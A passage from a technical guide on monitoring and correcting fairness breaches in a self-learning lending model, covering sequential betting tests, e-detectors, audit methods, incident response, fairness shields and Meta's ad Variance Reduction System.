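| A approved, B refused | 33% | 1.19 |
| A refused, B approved | 18% | 0.79 |
| Both the same | 49% | 0.99 |

The logarithm of wealth grows on average by 0.33 ln 1.19 + 0.18 ln 0.79 + 0.49 ln 0.99, or about 0.01, per pair. Wealth therefore reaches 40 after roughly ln 40 / 0.01, or 370, pairs. Group B supplies 2,000 applicants a month, so this takes about six days, though luck can make it shorter or longer.

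Pairing decisions one to one wastes data, because group A has four applicants for every one in group B. When several decisions from one group have accumulated, Chugg and colleagues bet with the average of those decisions. If the lender averages four decisions from group A for each one from group B, d varies less and the sceptic can safely bet more. With λ = 0.3, the alarm comes after about 230 bets, or three and a half days.

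### Why false alarms stay rare

While the gap is within the limit, d averages no more than ε, so the multiplier averages no more than 1 and the sceptic cannot expect to make money. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, then limits the chance that the sceptic's wealth ever reaches 40 to 1/40, provided it starts at 1 and never becomes negative.

Suppose the sceptic stops playing on reaching 40, and let p be the probability that this happens. The sceptic's average final wealth is then at least 40p. In a game that is fair or unfavourable, no rule for when to stop can raise that average above 1, so p can't exceed 1/40, or 2.5%. The chance that either of the two sceptics raises a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if the lender checks after every decision for years.

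This argument doesn't require independent decisions or a fixed model. Chugg and colleagues show that the bound still holds when both the model and the population change, so the test suits a lender that retrains every month. But the argument does require the gap to be within the limit at every step. If the gap is 8 points on Mondays and 2 points on other days, the monthly figure is about 3 and meets the lender's requirement, but the guarantee against false alarms no longer applies.

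The bound also fails if λ becomes negative, and the range that Chugg and colleagues give for tests with a tolerance includes negative values. A negative λ is harmless in a test for any gap at all, because a fair game stays fair whichever way the sceptic bets. With a tolerance, however, the sceptic is then betting that the gap is below the limit, and wins when the lender complies. If the second sceptic used λ = −0.16, the lender's usual 3-point gap would set off a false alarm in about eight days. The test should therefore keep λ at zero or above.

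### Choosing the size of the bet

The sceptic must choose λ before seeing the next pair. A small λ makes wealth grow slowly, and a large one can lose money even when the suspicion is correct. With λ = 0.5, the multipliers in the table become 1.475, 0.475 and 0.975, and wealth shrinks by about 1.8% per pair even though the gap is 15 points. The best λ is close to the average of d − ε divided by the average of its square, here 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2.

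The lender doesn't know the size of a breach in advance, so Chugg and colleagues adjust λ as data arrive, with a method called Online Newton Step. For the lender's test, with x = d − ε, the rule in its standard form is

λ(t + 1) = λ(t) + 2.22 × z(t) / (1 + z(1)² + … + z(t)²), where z(t) = x(t) / (1 + λ(t)x(t))

and the lender would keep the result between 0 and 0.5. The rule raises λ after a winning bet and lowers it after a losing one. The steps shrink as evidence accumulates. The first pair can push λ all the way to 0.5, but after 100 pairs one more moves it by only about 0.03 to 0.05.

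A simpler alternative is to divide the starting wealth among several fixed values of λ. *E-detectors* (2022), a paper on detecting changes in a stream of data, averages several bets this way because the size of the change is unknown. If the lender put half the wealth on λ = 0.2 and half on λ = 0.05, it would detect the drop to 45% in about a week.

### Small breaches take longest

If group B's approval rate falls only to 52%, the gap is 8 points. The best λ is then about 0.06, and wealth grows by less than 0.1% per pair. Raising the alarm takes about 4,000 pairs, or two months. A sceptic who kept λ at 0.2 would lose money and might never raise an alarm.

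Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected delay is at most of the order of

1/(gap − ε)² × log[1 / (α(gap − ε)²)]

so the distance from the limit matters much more than the permitted false alarm rate. The lender's excess over the limit falls from 10 points to 3 between the two examples, and the delay becomes about eleven times as long.

Small breaches can therefore do more harm before anyone notices. In the six days before the first alarm, about 44 people in group B would miss out on loans they would have got at the usual 57% approval rate, compared with about 200 in the two months before the second alarm.

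The betting test can be slower than an ordinary test. An ordinary test at the end of the first month, using all 10,000 decisions, would have about a two-in-three chance of catching the 8-point gap. But if the lender repeated that test every month and the true gap was exactly 5 points, it would have about a one-in-four chance of a false alarm each year. The betting test takes longer here because it guards against the false alarms that come from checking the data repeatedly.

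### Betting compared with permutation tests

Chugg and colleagues compared their method with permutation tests on data about credit defaults, US census respondents and health insurance. A permutation test shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data show a gap as large as the real one. They repeated the test on successive batches of data, both without a correction and with the halving allowance described above. They used models that violated equal opportunity by about 3 points in the credit data and 6 points in the insurance data.

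Without a correction, the permutation tests produced far too many false alarms. In a few cases they detected a real breach sooner than the betting test, but only with false alarm rates above 50%. With the correction, they were generally slower than the betting test. The betting test stayed within its permitted false alarm rate and was almost always the fastest method at any given rate.

In another experiment, a fair model ran for 400 steps before an unfair one replaced it. Even the corrected permutation test sometimes exceeded its permitted false alarm rate, because it shuffles early and late decisions as if they were interchangeable. This is a serious weakness when monitoring a system that keeps learning.

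In their experiments, Chugg and colleagues tested whether any gap existed, which is easier than testing whether a gap exceeds a tolerance. They also didn't compare betting with other sequential methods, so the results support using betting instead of repeated batch tests but don't show that betting is the best way to monitor continuously.

The same paper weights each decision so that the bet also works on samples that over-represent some people. The lender could use this method to monitor equal opportunity with its small random sample of loans to applicants it would otherwise refuse. But the largest weight limits the size of every bet, so detecting a breach would take much longer with a sample in which one loan represents 20 applicants.

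### When a good record delays the alarm

While the lender complies, the sceptic loses money. With the usual 3-point gap and λ = 0.2, the sceptic's wealth shrinks by about 1.4% per pair and is below one trillionth after one month. If group B's approval rate then falls to 45%, wealth takes nearly seven weeks to climb back to 40, compared with six days from a fresh start. Adjusting λ reduces the loss, because λ stays near zero while the lender complies, but the rule must then relearn the right bet.

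The simplest remedy is to reset the wealth to 1 whenever a new model goes into service. Each reset adds another chance of a false alarm, so with twelve releases a year the lender would divide its 5% false-alarm allowance by twelve, which raises the alarm threshold from 40 to 480. The lender would detect the drop to 45% in about nine days. It would almost certainly miss the drop to 52%, because detecting that takes about 6,700 pairs and each month has only 2,000. To catch slow breaches, the lender could keep a second bet running across releases and split the allowance between the two bets.

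An e-detector detects breaches that can start at any moment. One common version starts a new bet with every pair and adds up the wealth of all the bets, so some bet always begins close to the start of a breach. A monitor that restarts forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so researchers judge such methods by the average time until a false alarm and the average delay in detecting a real change. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a survey of the field, defines both measures.

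*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives the guarantee for this kind of sum. If the alarm threshold is A, the average time to a false alarm is at least A steps, and the chance of a false alarm within m steps is at most m/A. To keep the lender's chance of a false alarm to at most 2.5% a year in each direction, A would have to be 24,000 / 0.025, or 960,000. The drop to 45% would then take at most about three weeks to detect, however long the lender had complied beforehand.

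These guarantees depend on assumptions that real data can violate. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed real forecast streams through e-detectors, which raised an alarm in 135 of 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper concludes that switching detectors doesn't repair a false assumption, and recommends counting alarms on clean data before relying on the theory. The lender could replay several months of decisions that it has already found compliant. If the monitor raises alarms in most of those months, either an assumption or the code is wrong.

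### Brief breaches that reverse

Suppose group B's approval rate falls to 45% for three days and then recovers because an engineer fixes a faulty data feed. With λ = 0.2, wealth grows from 1 to about 7.5, then falls back below 1 within about two days. The alarm never goes off, although about 24 people in group B missed out on loans.

Chugg and colleagues guarantee detection only if the gap eventually stays above the limit. They argue that promising to catch every short breach would place too great a burden on the growth of wealth. A test of those three days alone would probably have found the breach, but the lender would have needed to know which three days to test. If engineering records show that a data feed failed on a certain date, the lender can examine the decisions from that period without waiting for a statistical alarm.

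### Live estimates with RTLola and FairMon

A lender may also want a live display of several measures, with timing rules such as "count only defaults within twelve months". In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues wrote such rules in RTLola, a language also used to monitor unmanned aircraft. An RTLola specification names the incoming data, defines the quantities to compute from them and sets the conditions that trigger an alarm.

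Early estimates fluctuate a lot, so the researchers add imaginary earlier cases to the real ones. If a group has n applicants and k approvals, its estimated approval rate is

(k + γκ) / (n + κ)

where γ is a prior guess at the rate and κ is the number of imaginary cases. With γ = 0.5 and κ = 24, a group whose first five applicants are all refused has an estimated rate of 41% instead of 0%. The imaginary cases matter less as real ones accumulate.

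In simulated hiring where men had a 50% chance of a job and women had a 20% chance, the monitor raised steady alarms from about step 85, with the allowed gap set at 10 percentage points. It raised none when both groups had a 50% chance.

The prior doesn't guarantee any particular false alarm rate, so the user has to tune it. In simulations of university seminar places, Baumeister and colleagues compared random allocation with a method designed to equalise acceptance rates. Random allocation triggered 187 times as many alarms as the equalising method with κ = 80, but only about 6 times as many with κ = 30. Tuning is harder when the normal gap is close to the limit. After one week at the lender's usual gap of 3 points, the raw estimate would still have about a one-in-five chance of exceeding the 5-point limit.

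A badly chosen prior can also create an apparent gap. Suppose the lender approves 60% of group A's 8,000 applicants and 60% of a subgroup of 200. With γ = 0.5 and κ = 100, the estimates are 59.9% and 56.7%, a gap of 3.2 points, because the prior pulls the smaller group's estimate further towards 50%. Setting γ to the overall approval rate would largely avoid this.

The researchers then replayed COMPAS risk scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, with a limit of 10 percentage points on differences in error rates. A high-risk label counts as a false positive only after two years without a new offence, so the monitor could not assess false positives for the first two years. Once those outcomes were available, it detected unfairness in less than a month, and the gap stayed well above the limit.

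Baumeister and colleagues consider the two-year wait minor for a tool that courts use for a long time. That is reasonable for a score that stays fixed, but a lender that retrains its model every month would also need an early check on approvals.

Writing these specifications by hand is laborious, and Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, made it easier. Their tool adds probability operators to RTLola, which cut the COMPAS rule on true positives from 30 lines to 13. The lender's limit, applied to the latest 30 days, would take one line:

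`trigger abs(approved.prob(given: a, over: 30d) - approved.prob(given: ¬a, over: 30d)) > 0.05`

The tool also draws live plots and marks each alarm with a red bar. Its designers connected it to an EU database in which large online platforms must report their moderation decisions. In the Google Play Store's records for December 2025, the automated share of decisions stayed above 90% for Italian and English content. For German content, the share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends. A single monthly figure would have hidden this pattern. The designers suggest that a shortage of fluent moderators may explain the differences between languages, but the records alone can't confirm this.

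### Running margins of error

A simple trigger ignores how much data a gap is based on. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that report the gap with a margin of error after every observation. In tests on simplified lending and college admission, updates took 13 to 54 microseconds on average, which would be fast enough for the lender.

The monitor's margin can be pointwise or uniform. A pointwise margin has a 95% chance of containing the true gap at any one chosen moment. Cano and colleagues point out that a monitor using this margin will almost certainly be wrong at some point if it runs forever. A uniform margin has a 95% chance of containing the true gap at all moments at once, including future ones, so the lender can check the monitor as often as it likes.

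For 2,000 pairs of decisions, Henzinger and colleagues' formulas give a pointwise margin of about ±6 points and a uniform margin of about ±13.5. If group B's approval rate fell to 45%, the uniform margin would need about 3,700 pairs, or eight weeks, to exclude a gap of 5 points, compared with 370 pairs for the betting test with a well-chosen λ. The uniform margin is still useful because it shows roughly how large the gap is, while the sceptic's wealth only measures the evidence that the gap exceeds the limit.

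These margins also hold only if the system's underlying behaviour is fixed, so the lender would have to start again with each new model. Cano and colleagues describe an exception. If each decision shifts the approval probability by a known amount, the monitor can subtract the accumulated shifts, estimate the starting probability and add the shifts back to get the current one. This might suit a system with a simple published update rule, but a lender that retrains a complex model rarely knows such a rule in advance.

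Detecting a breach is far harder when information is hidden, and good logs are a better solution than more elaborate statistics. In one lending simulation, the monitor could observe only part of the system's state and had to allow for a very slow return to typical behaviour. Henzinger and colleagues estimated that it would need about a trillion observations, or millions of years at the lender's rate, to bring its margin for the approval gap down to 10 points.

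### Drift detectors look for change

Many machine-learning teams already run drift detectors, which look for changes in a stream of data. A common one, ADWIN (adaptive windowing), keeps a window of recent results, compares the older part with the newer part, and drops the older part when the two differ too much. *Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams* (2023) applies ADWIN to fairness as well as accuracy. Its system starts collecting a new window when the change reaches a warning level and replaces the old window once the change is large enough. *A Retrospective of the Tutorial on Opportunities and Challenges* (2024) describes several other learning systems that combine drift detection with fairness.

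ADWIN detects changes in the gap, not breaches of the limit. If the lender's gap had been 13 points since the first day, ADWIN would raise no alarm. If the gap rose from 0 to 4 points, ADWIN could raise an alarm while the lender was still within its limit. A slow rise from 4 points to 6 might cross the limit before ADWIN detected it. Drift detectors are therefore a poor test of compliance, but they can help the lender work out when a breach began and which model version was running.

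*FairCanary* (2021) notes that the most popular detectors for concept drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, also assume that outcome labels are available immediately. The FairCanary system instead tracks changes in the model's predictions, which the lender could do without waiting for repayments.

Once repayments arrive, the lender needs to distinguish a fault in the model from a general rise in defaults. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) proposes an anytime-valid monthly test that takes the month's total number of defaults as given and checks whether the model's scores still separate risky loans from safe ones as sharply as they should. A recession that raised every borrower's odds of default in the same proportion would not trigger it. The test doesn't compare groups, but the lender could run it separately for each one.

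### Many groups at once

With several groups, the lender can run several bets and raise the threshold to allow for the added chance of a false alarm. To test whether J + 1 groups all have the same approval rate, Chugg and colleagues compare each group only with the next one on the list, which is enough because if any two groups differ, at least one neighbouring pair must differ. This takes J bets, each with a threshold of J/α.

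This shortcut doesn't work with a tolerance. Four groups with approval rates of 60%, 56%, 52% and 48% would pass every comparison between neighbours at a 5-point limit, although the first and last are 12 points apart. The lender should instead compare each named subgroup with group A, or compare every pair.

Monitoring more subgroups delays detection surprisingly little. Ten subgroups with bets in both directions need a threshold of 20 / 0.05, or 400, instead of 40 for one. Because wealth grows exponentially, reaching the higher threshold takes only about 60% longer. In the earlier case of a subgroup with 200 applicants a month and a 37% approval rate, the lender would detect the breach in about four weeks with a well-chosen λ, compared with two and a half weeks if it monitored only that subgroup.

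The lender can still miss bias against a subgroup that nobody thought to specify. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes sequential tests on individual reports of harm to find subgroups in which reports accumulate unusually fast. The lender could apply these tests to complaints. But people in some groups may complain less often about the same treatment, so an absence of complaints from a subgroup is weak evidence that the lender treats it fairly.

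### Outside auditors with limited access

An outside auditor usually can't inspect the lender's logs or model, but it can submit applicant profiles and observe the results, often with a cap on the number of queries. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a test for this situation that tolerates a gap of up to 5 points. After each query, the test finds the explanation that best fits the data with a gap above 5 points and the one that best fits with a gap within 5 points, then takes the ratio of their likelihoods. If the logarithm of this ratio reaches 2.77, the auditor reports a breach. If it falls to −1.56, the auditor reports compliance. Otherwise, the queries continue up to a maximum of 4,000.

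They tested models that predict high incomes and compared the results for men and women. The table shows the average number of queries over 20 runs for two of the models. Logits are the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities.

| Gap in positive predictions | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |

The auditor needed far fewer queries with access to logits, but the tests on scores and logits compare the groups' average values, and two groups can have the same average score but different approval rates. In tests of equal opportunity on two compliant models, the auditor usually reached a verdict from decisions or scores but often couldn't reach one from logits, even though logits carry more information.

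Audits of models near the limit often ended without a verdict. For two models with equal-opportunity gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points, between 70% and 80% of the decision-only runs were inconclusive. A fixed test on 3,362 cases was right every time, but this was almost certain to happen because the test used all the cases from which the researchers had calculated the correct answer.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim an exact false alarm rate for their thresholds. In one setting, their method reported a breach in 2 of 20 runs, though the model's gap was under 1 point. An auditor whose findings could lead to a penalty would be safer with the betting test, whose false alarm rate is backed by a proof. Chugg and colleagues add an option for an audit that runs out of queries. The auditor draws a random number between 0 and 1 and reports a breach if the sceptic's wealth is at least that number times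 the threshold. This is statistically valid if the auditor draws only once, but few lenders would accept a verdict that depended on a random draw.

The lender isn't shown to comply just because the betting test raises no alarm. To show that the lender does not favour group A by more than 5 points, the auditor would have to bet the other way, that the gap is below this limit. If the true gap were 3 points, this would take about 7,300 pairs of real decisions, or between three and four months, at a 5% risk of error. By then the lender would have replaced its model several times, so an auditor who can submit test profiles should ask the lender to keep one version available until the audit ends.

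### Choosing a method

| What the operator wants to know | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gap exceeded the limit since this model's release? | Betting test, restarted at each release | Slow when the gap is just above the limit |
| Has a breach begun after a long period of compliance? | E-detector | Will eventually raise a false alarm |
| Did a known incident cause a brief breach? | Ordinary test of the affected days, run once | Someone has to know which days to test |
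| How large is the gap? | Interval monitor with a uniform margin | Wide margins, and each new model needs a fresh start |
| How are several measures developing, including some that depend on later events? | RTLola or FairMon | No guaranteed false alarm rate, so it needs tuning on simulated data |
| When did the system's behaviour change? | Drift detector such as ADWIN | Can miss a breach that was there from the start |
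| Is a subgroup that nobody named in advance being harmed? | Sequential test on complaints | Some groups complain less than others |
| Does an outside system comply, judging from a few thousand queries? | Sequential likelihood-ratio test | Often inconclusive near the limit, with no exact error guarantee |

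## Responding to an alarm and correcting outputs in service

Suppose the lender's monitor raises an alarm. Over the past week the lender approved 60% of group A but only 45% of group B, so the gap is 15 points and the limit is 5. At that rate group B will get 900 loans a month instead of the usual 1,140, which means that about eight people a day are losing out. The lender should work in this order:

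1. Confirm the data behind the alarm.
2. Stop further learning.
3. Limit the harm to new applicants.
4. Find the cause.
5. Correct the outputs.
6. Review the decisions from the period of the breach.

Containment comes before diagnosis because finding a cause can take weeks, and the lender can protect new applicants without knowing it.

### Checking the data and pausing updates

Sometimes the fault is in the records. Suppose a new application form causes the logging software to count abandoned forms as refusals. If 533 people in group B gave up halfway and hardly anyone in group A did, the log would show 1,140 approvals out of 2,533 applications, which is also 45%, although the model hasn't changed. Staff can catch this by comparing the log with the number of completed applications and reading a few dozen of the files logged as refusals. They should also check that the group labels come from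 the same source as before. A deadline of one working day for these checks is sensible, because people tend to keep checking a figure they don't like.

The lender can stop further learning while those checks are running. If the breach is real, the next model would otherwise train on data affected by it. Group B would supply 240 fewer repayment records a month, a fall of 21%, and the missing records would be those of people the model had wrongly refused. An update during the investigation would also change the model that staff are investigating. If the gap then shrank, nobody could tell whether the correction or the update was responsible.

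Pausing retraining does the lender little harm, because skipping one monthly update keeps its model in service for two months instead of one. A pause of the same length would do more harm to a fraud detector that has to keep up with criminals' latest methods.

The pause has to cover every way the system learns, including stored notes and updates from user ratings. Logging should continue, but records from the breach should be marked so that the people preparing the next training set can find them.

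### Four ways to contain the harm

The lender can return to an earlier model, switch to a simpler rule, send decisions to human reviewers or withdraw the system. The table gives possible results for the lender.

| Containment | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to a version that met the limit | 60% | 57% | 3 points |
| Rollback to a version that was already drifting | 60% | 51% | 9 points |
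| Fallback rule that approves only the upper income band | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Reviewers who see and mostly follow the model's advice | 60% | 46% | 14 points |
| Withdrawal, with no lending | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Rollback is usually the fastest choice and, if the earlier version was sound, the best. It fails when the fault built up over several updates, since the previous model may have most of the same bias. The lack of an alarm last month doesn't show that last month's version was good, because monitors can take months to detect a small breach. The lender can run current applications through each saved version and restore the latest one that meets the limit. Rollback also fails if the applicants or the data feed have changed, and it leaves stored notes in place.

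Staff can understand a fallback rule and work out its effects beforehand. But simple rules can be more unequal than the model they replace. In the earlier example, half of group A and 40% of group B were in the upper income band, so a rule that approved only that band would produce twice the permitted approval gap. The lender should choose and test its fallback rule before it needs one.

Human review works only if reviewers judge independently of the model. If they can see its recommendation and reverse only 24 of the 240 extra refusals in group B, the group's approval rate rises from 45% to only about 46%. This is a realistic worry, because participants in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues closely followed a biased AI. Hiding the recommendation helps but takes more work. The lender refuses about 4,300 people a month during the breach, and reviewing all their files at 20 minutes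 each would take more than 1,400 hours. It could instead review only applicants near the cut-off, from both groups.

Withdrawing the service would reduce the fairness gap to zero but give applicants the worst result, since 5,700 people a month would lose loans that the faulty model would have approved. Withdrawal makes sense where a wrong decision is hard to reverse, such as a detention or a medical intervention, or where another provider can take over at once. A lender might withdraw a single product and keep the rest running.

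### Finding the cause by replay

The most informative test is to run this month's applicants through the previous version of the model, without acting on the results. If that version approves 57% of group B, the update caused the 12-point fall, because the old model would have approved these applicants at the usual rate. If it approves 45%, the fall came from a change in the applicants. If it approves 51%, each cause explains about half of the fall.

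Replay is also more precise than comparing this month with last month, because both versions score the same people. If the two versions give different results for 15% of group B's 2,000 applicants, the margin of error on the 12-point difference is about 1.6 points. Comparing two months with different applicants would give a margin of about 3.1 points.

A result of 45% could also come from a fault in the input data. If a data feed stops sending income from part-time work and both versions treat missing income as zero, both will refuse people they used to approve, even though the applicants haven't changed. Staff can rule this out by comparing some original application forms with the inputs in the log. They should also run both versions with the same cut-off, or a change of lending policy will look like a change in the model.

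If the update is at fault, the lender can narrow the search by building two test models, one with the new code and the old training records, and the other with the old code and the new records. The fault is in the new part of whichever model reproduces the 45%. Replay can't show which version was right about the people who got different decisions. The lender needs repayment records to determine that, and it will have none for those it refused.

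### When the applicants have changed

Suppose the lender offers two types of loan. It approves 70% of applicants for the first and 30% for the second, whichever group they belong to. If 75% of group A but only 37.5% of group B apply for the first type, the approval rates are:

- group A: 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%
- group B: 0.375 × 70% + 0.625 × 30% = 45%

The overall gap is 15 points, but there is no gap within either type of loan, just as there was none within the income bands in the earlier example. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Baumeister and colleagues give the example of a university that appears to admit men and women unequally because they apply to different departments, each of which treats them alike. They suggest using conditional statistical parity in such cases.

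Rollback would do nothing here, but the gap still breaches the lender's written limit unless the lender had accepted loan type as a justification before the alarm. If staff could add justifications after an alarm, they could search through dozens of factors until one happened to explain the gap.

Even an accepted factor should be examined, because it may itself reflect bias. At the same two approval rates, group B's usual overall rate of 57% means that 67.5% of its applicants used to choose the first loan, so 600 people a month have moved to the second, which is harder to get. Their needs may have changed. Or the lender's website may have begun to recommend the second loan to them, or an advertising platform may have stopped showing them the first. In those last two cases, the bias is in a different part of the lender's business, and 500 of the 600 would have to move back before the gap fell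 to 5 points.

The difference between 70% and 30% may also be unjustified. If 90% of borrowers repay the first loan and 97% repay the second, the lender may be stricter about the second than its risk requires, which disadvantages group B. The gap is fair only if people chose freely between the loans and each loan has a sound standard, and an equal approval rate within each type doesn't prove either condition.

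### Separate cut-offs for each group

When no earlier version is good enough, the lender can correct the outputs without changing the model. The simplest method is to lower the cut-off for group B. Another 200 approvals a month would raise the group's approval rate from 45% to 55% and narrow the gap from 15 points to 5.

How the correction affects accuracy depends on why the gap arose. Suppose the lender earns €300 on a loan that a borrower repays and loses €1,700 on a default. It breaks even at an 85% chance of repayment, which is its normal cut-off, and it finds its 200 extra borrowers by lowering the cut-off to 80% for group B. If the scores are right, about 165 of the 200 will repay, and the correction costs the lender €10,000 a month and leaves about 35 people with debts they can't repay. But if a faulty update has understated group B's chances and 90% will really repay, the correction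 makes the lender's decisions more accurate and earns it €20,000.

Separate cut-offs carry a serious legal risk. The lender would refuse a member of group A with a score of 83% and approve a member of group B with the same score. If the groups are ethnic, this could be challenged as direct discrimination under EU law, even though it is meant to correct a bias. The EU's racial equality directive allows member states to adopt measures that compensate for disadvantage, but a private lender can't safely assume that this covers its own policy. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race or sex in credit decisions, and an explicit racial cut-off would be hard to defend. The lender needs legal advice before using this method, even briefly.

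The method also requires knowing every new applicant's group at the moment of decision. That fits poorly with Article 4a of the AI Act, which makes firms delete sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Inferred labels don't solve the problem. If 30% of the people labeled group B belong to group A, as in the earlier example, then 60 of the 200 extra loans will go to group A, and the gap will fall only to about 9 points.

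In a self-learning system, a fixed correction can also stay in place after the fault is gone. Suppose the next update restores group B's normal rate of 57%, but the lower cut-off still adds 200 approvals. Group B's rate rises to 67%, and the lender is in breach again, with a gap of 7 points in the other direction. Any such correction should expire when a new model goes into service.

### Fairness shields

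A fixed cut-off can still miss the target in a particular month, because applicants vary. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) proposes a program, called a shield, that sits between the model and the final decision and keeps the gap within a limit on every run. For each applicant, the shield receives the applicant's group, the model's recommendation and the penalty for overriding it. It then either passes on the recommendation or reverses it, whereas the kind of monitor described earlier can only warn, as Henzinger and colleagues point out.

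The shield must meet the limit at the end of a set number of decisions, at the lowest expected cost. It finds the best policy by working backwards. Let v be the expected cost still to come. At the end of the period, v is 0 if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it isn't. Before the end,

v(record so far) = Σ θ(x) × min{ v(record, keep), c + v(record, change) }

where x is a possible next case, θ(x) its probability and c the cost of overriding the recommendation.

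Suppose the limit is 10 points and two applicants remain, both from group B. The lender has approved three of five applicants in group A and two of three in group B. To stay within the limit, it must approve exactly one of the last two, bringing group B to three of five. The model refuses the first and has a 45% chance of approving the second. Each override carries a penalty of 1.

- If the shield keeps the refusal, it must make sure that the second applicant gets a loan. The expected cost is 0.55 × 1 = 0.55.
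- If it reverses the refusal, it must make sure that the second applicant doesn't get one. The expected cost is 1 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.45.

So the shield keeps the refusal. The calculation would be enormous if it had to consider every possible sequence of decisions, but for approval rates it needs only four running totals, which count the applicants and approvals in each group.

Cano and colleagues tested shields on four datasets about income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing. Models without a shield broke the approval-rate limit in 44% of cases and the equal-opportunity limit in 65%. Shielded models always met the limit at the end of the period. Cano and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small in most cases, which is true for approval rates. With a 10-point limit, the loss was under 4% for every combination of dataset and group except age in the bank data, where it reached almost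 9%. For equal opportunity, the loss was at least 8% in six of the seven combinations and above 50% on the German credit data.

Meeting the limit in each period doesn't guarantee meeting it overall. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two periods. In the first, 90 come from group A, and the lender approves 80% of each group. In the second, 90 come from group B, and it approves 20% of each group. The gap in approval rates is zero in each period, but over the two together the lender has approved 74% of group A and 26% of group B. To address this, Cano and colleagues' "dynamic" shield recalculates from the full record at the start of each period. It met the limit in every run of their tests, though the guarantee requires enough applicants from each group.

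Shields are awkward for the invented lender. An equal-opportunity shield needs prompt feedback on whether each decision was correct, but the lender never learns whether its refusals were. The shield's calculation also assumes that the mix of applicants and recommendations stays constant, and retraining can change that mix. If the mix changes, the limit still holds, but the shield may override more decisions than necessary.

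A bigger problem is that the approval-rate shield may need too much memory to cover a full month. It used about 30 megabytes for 100 decisions, and memory can grow with the fourth power of the number of decisions, so a month of 10,000 could need about three petabytes. The lender could shield batches of 100 instead, but each would contain only about 20 people from group B. At the lender's normal approval rates, chance alone would push the gap in approval rates above 5 points in about two-thirds of those batches, so the shield would keep overriding a model that meets its monthly limit.

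Applicants may also find the results hard to accept. In the example above, the last applicant's loan depends entirely on what happened to the previous applicant. Someone with a strong file could be refused a loan because the quota for that batch was full. A shield is easier to justify for a single hiring round than for loans, because an employer has to balance a group of decisions.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

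Meta has corrected the outputs of a live system on a far larger scale. In June 2022 the US government alleged that the company's algorithms for delivering housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing, but under the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) it agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would bring the mix of people who saw a housing ad closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced the system's launch in January 2023 and a plan to extend it to job and credit ads.

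The eligible audience consists of users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. Each user counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw. The VRS compares each group's share of this audience with its share of the ad's actual displays, or impressions:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but women receive 60% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and postcode.

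The correction takes place in the auction that determines which ad a user sees. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* gives the formula:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

The VRS multiplies the bid. Suppose an ad has a bid of $10, a 2% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.05. Its value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25, so it loses to a rival at 0.30. A multiplier of 1.5 raises its value to 0.35, and it wins. A machine-learning module determines whether to adjust the bid up or down, using the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user. The module doesn't receive anyone's race or sex, so this method is less direct than a separate cut-off for each group, but the summary may contain information closely related to race or sex.

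The settlement set targets for "coverage", the share of housing ads whose variance stayed below 5% or 10%. The consultancy Guidehouse checked Meta's results every four months. The table compares figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions from Guidehouse's first report with those for May to August 2024 from its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Variance | First report: target / result | Fifth report: target / result |
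|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 82.6% / 89.7% | 91.7% / 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% / 81.6% | 84.5% / 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 72.2% / 77.2% | 81.0% / 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 54.3% / 56.7% | 61.0% / 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and the results improved as the targets rose. But even in the fifth report, 31% of these ads had a racial variance above 5%. Guidehouse's check was also narrow. It recalculated the percentages from totals that Meta supplied and, because it had no individual records, tested the method on invented data. It found the results were sensitive to the probability threshold for estimating race, but considered Meta's 50% threshold reasonable.

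For the external evaluation, researchers bought 36 pairs of ads, with the VRS active for one ad in each pair. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the racial variance was above 10% for every ad without the VRS, but below 10% for every ad with it and below 5% for 15 of them. This is good evidence that the VRS changed delivery, but weaker evidence of how close it came to its target. The researchers couldn't see the eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the VRS, which almost guarantees that those ads look close to the target.

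The VRS looked much less effective when Meta extended it to job and credit ads. When the researchers labelled a hair-product ad as housing, about 43–44% of its audience was Black. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55–60%, not far from the 60–65% without the VRS. This test used only one ad, on three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied a looser standard where it had no legal target to meet.

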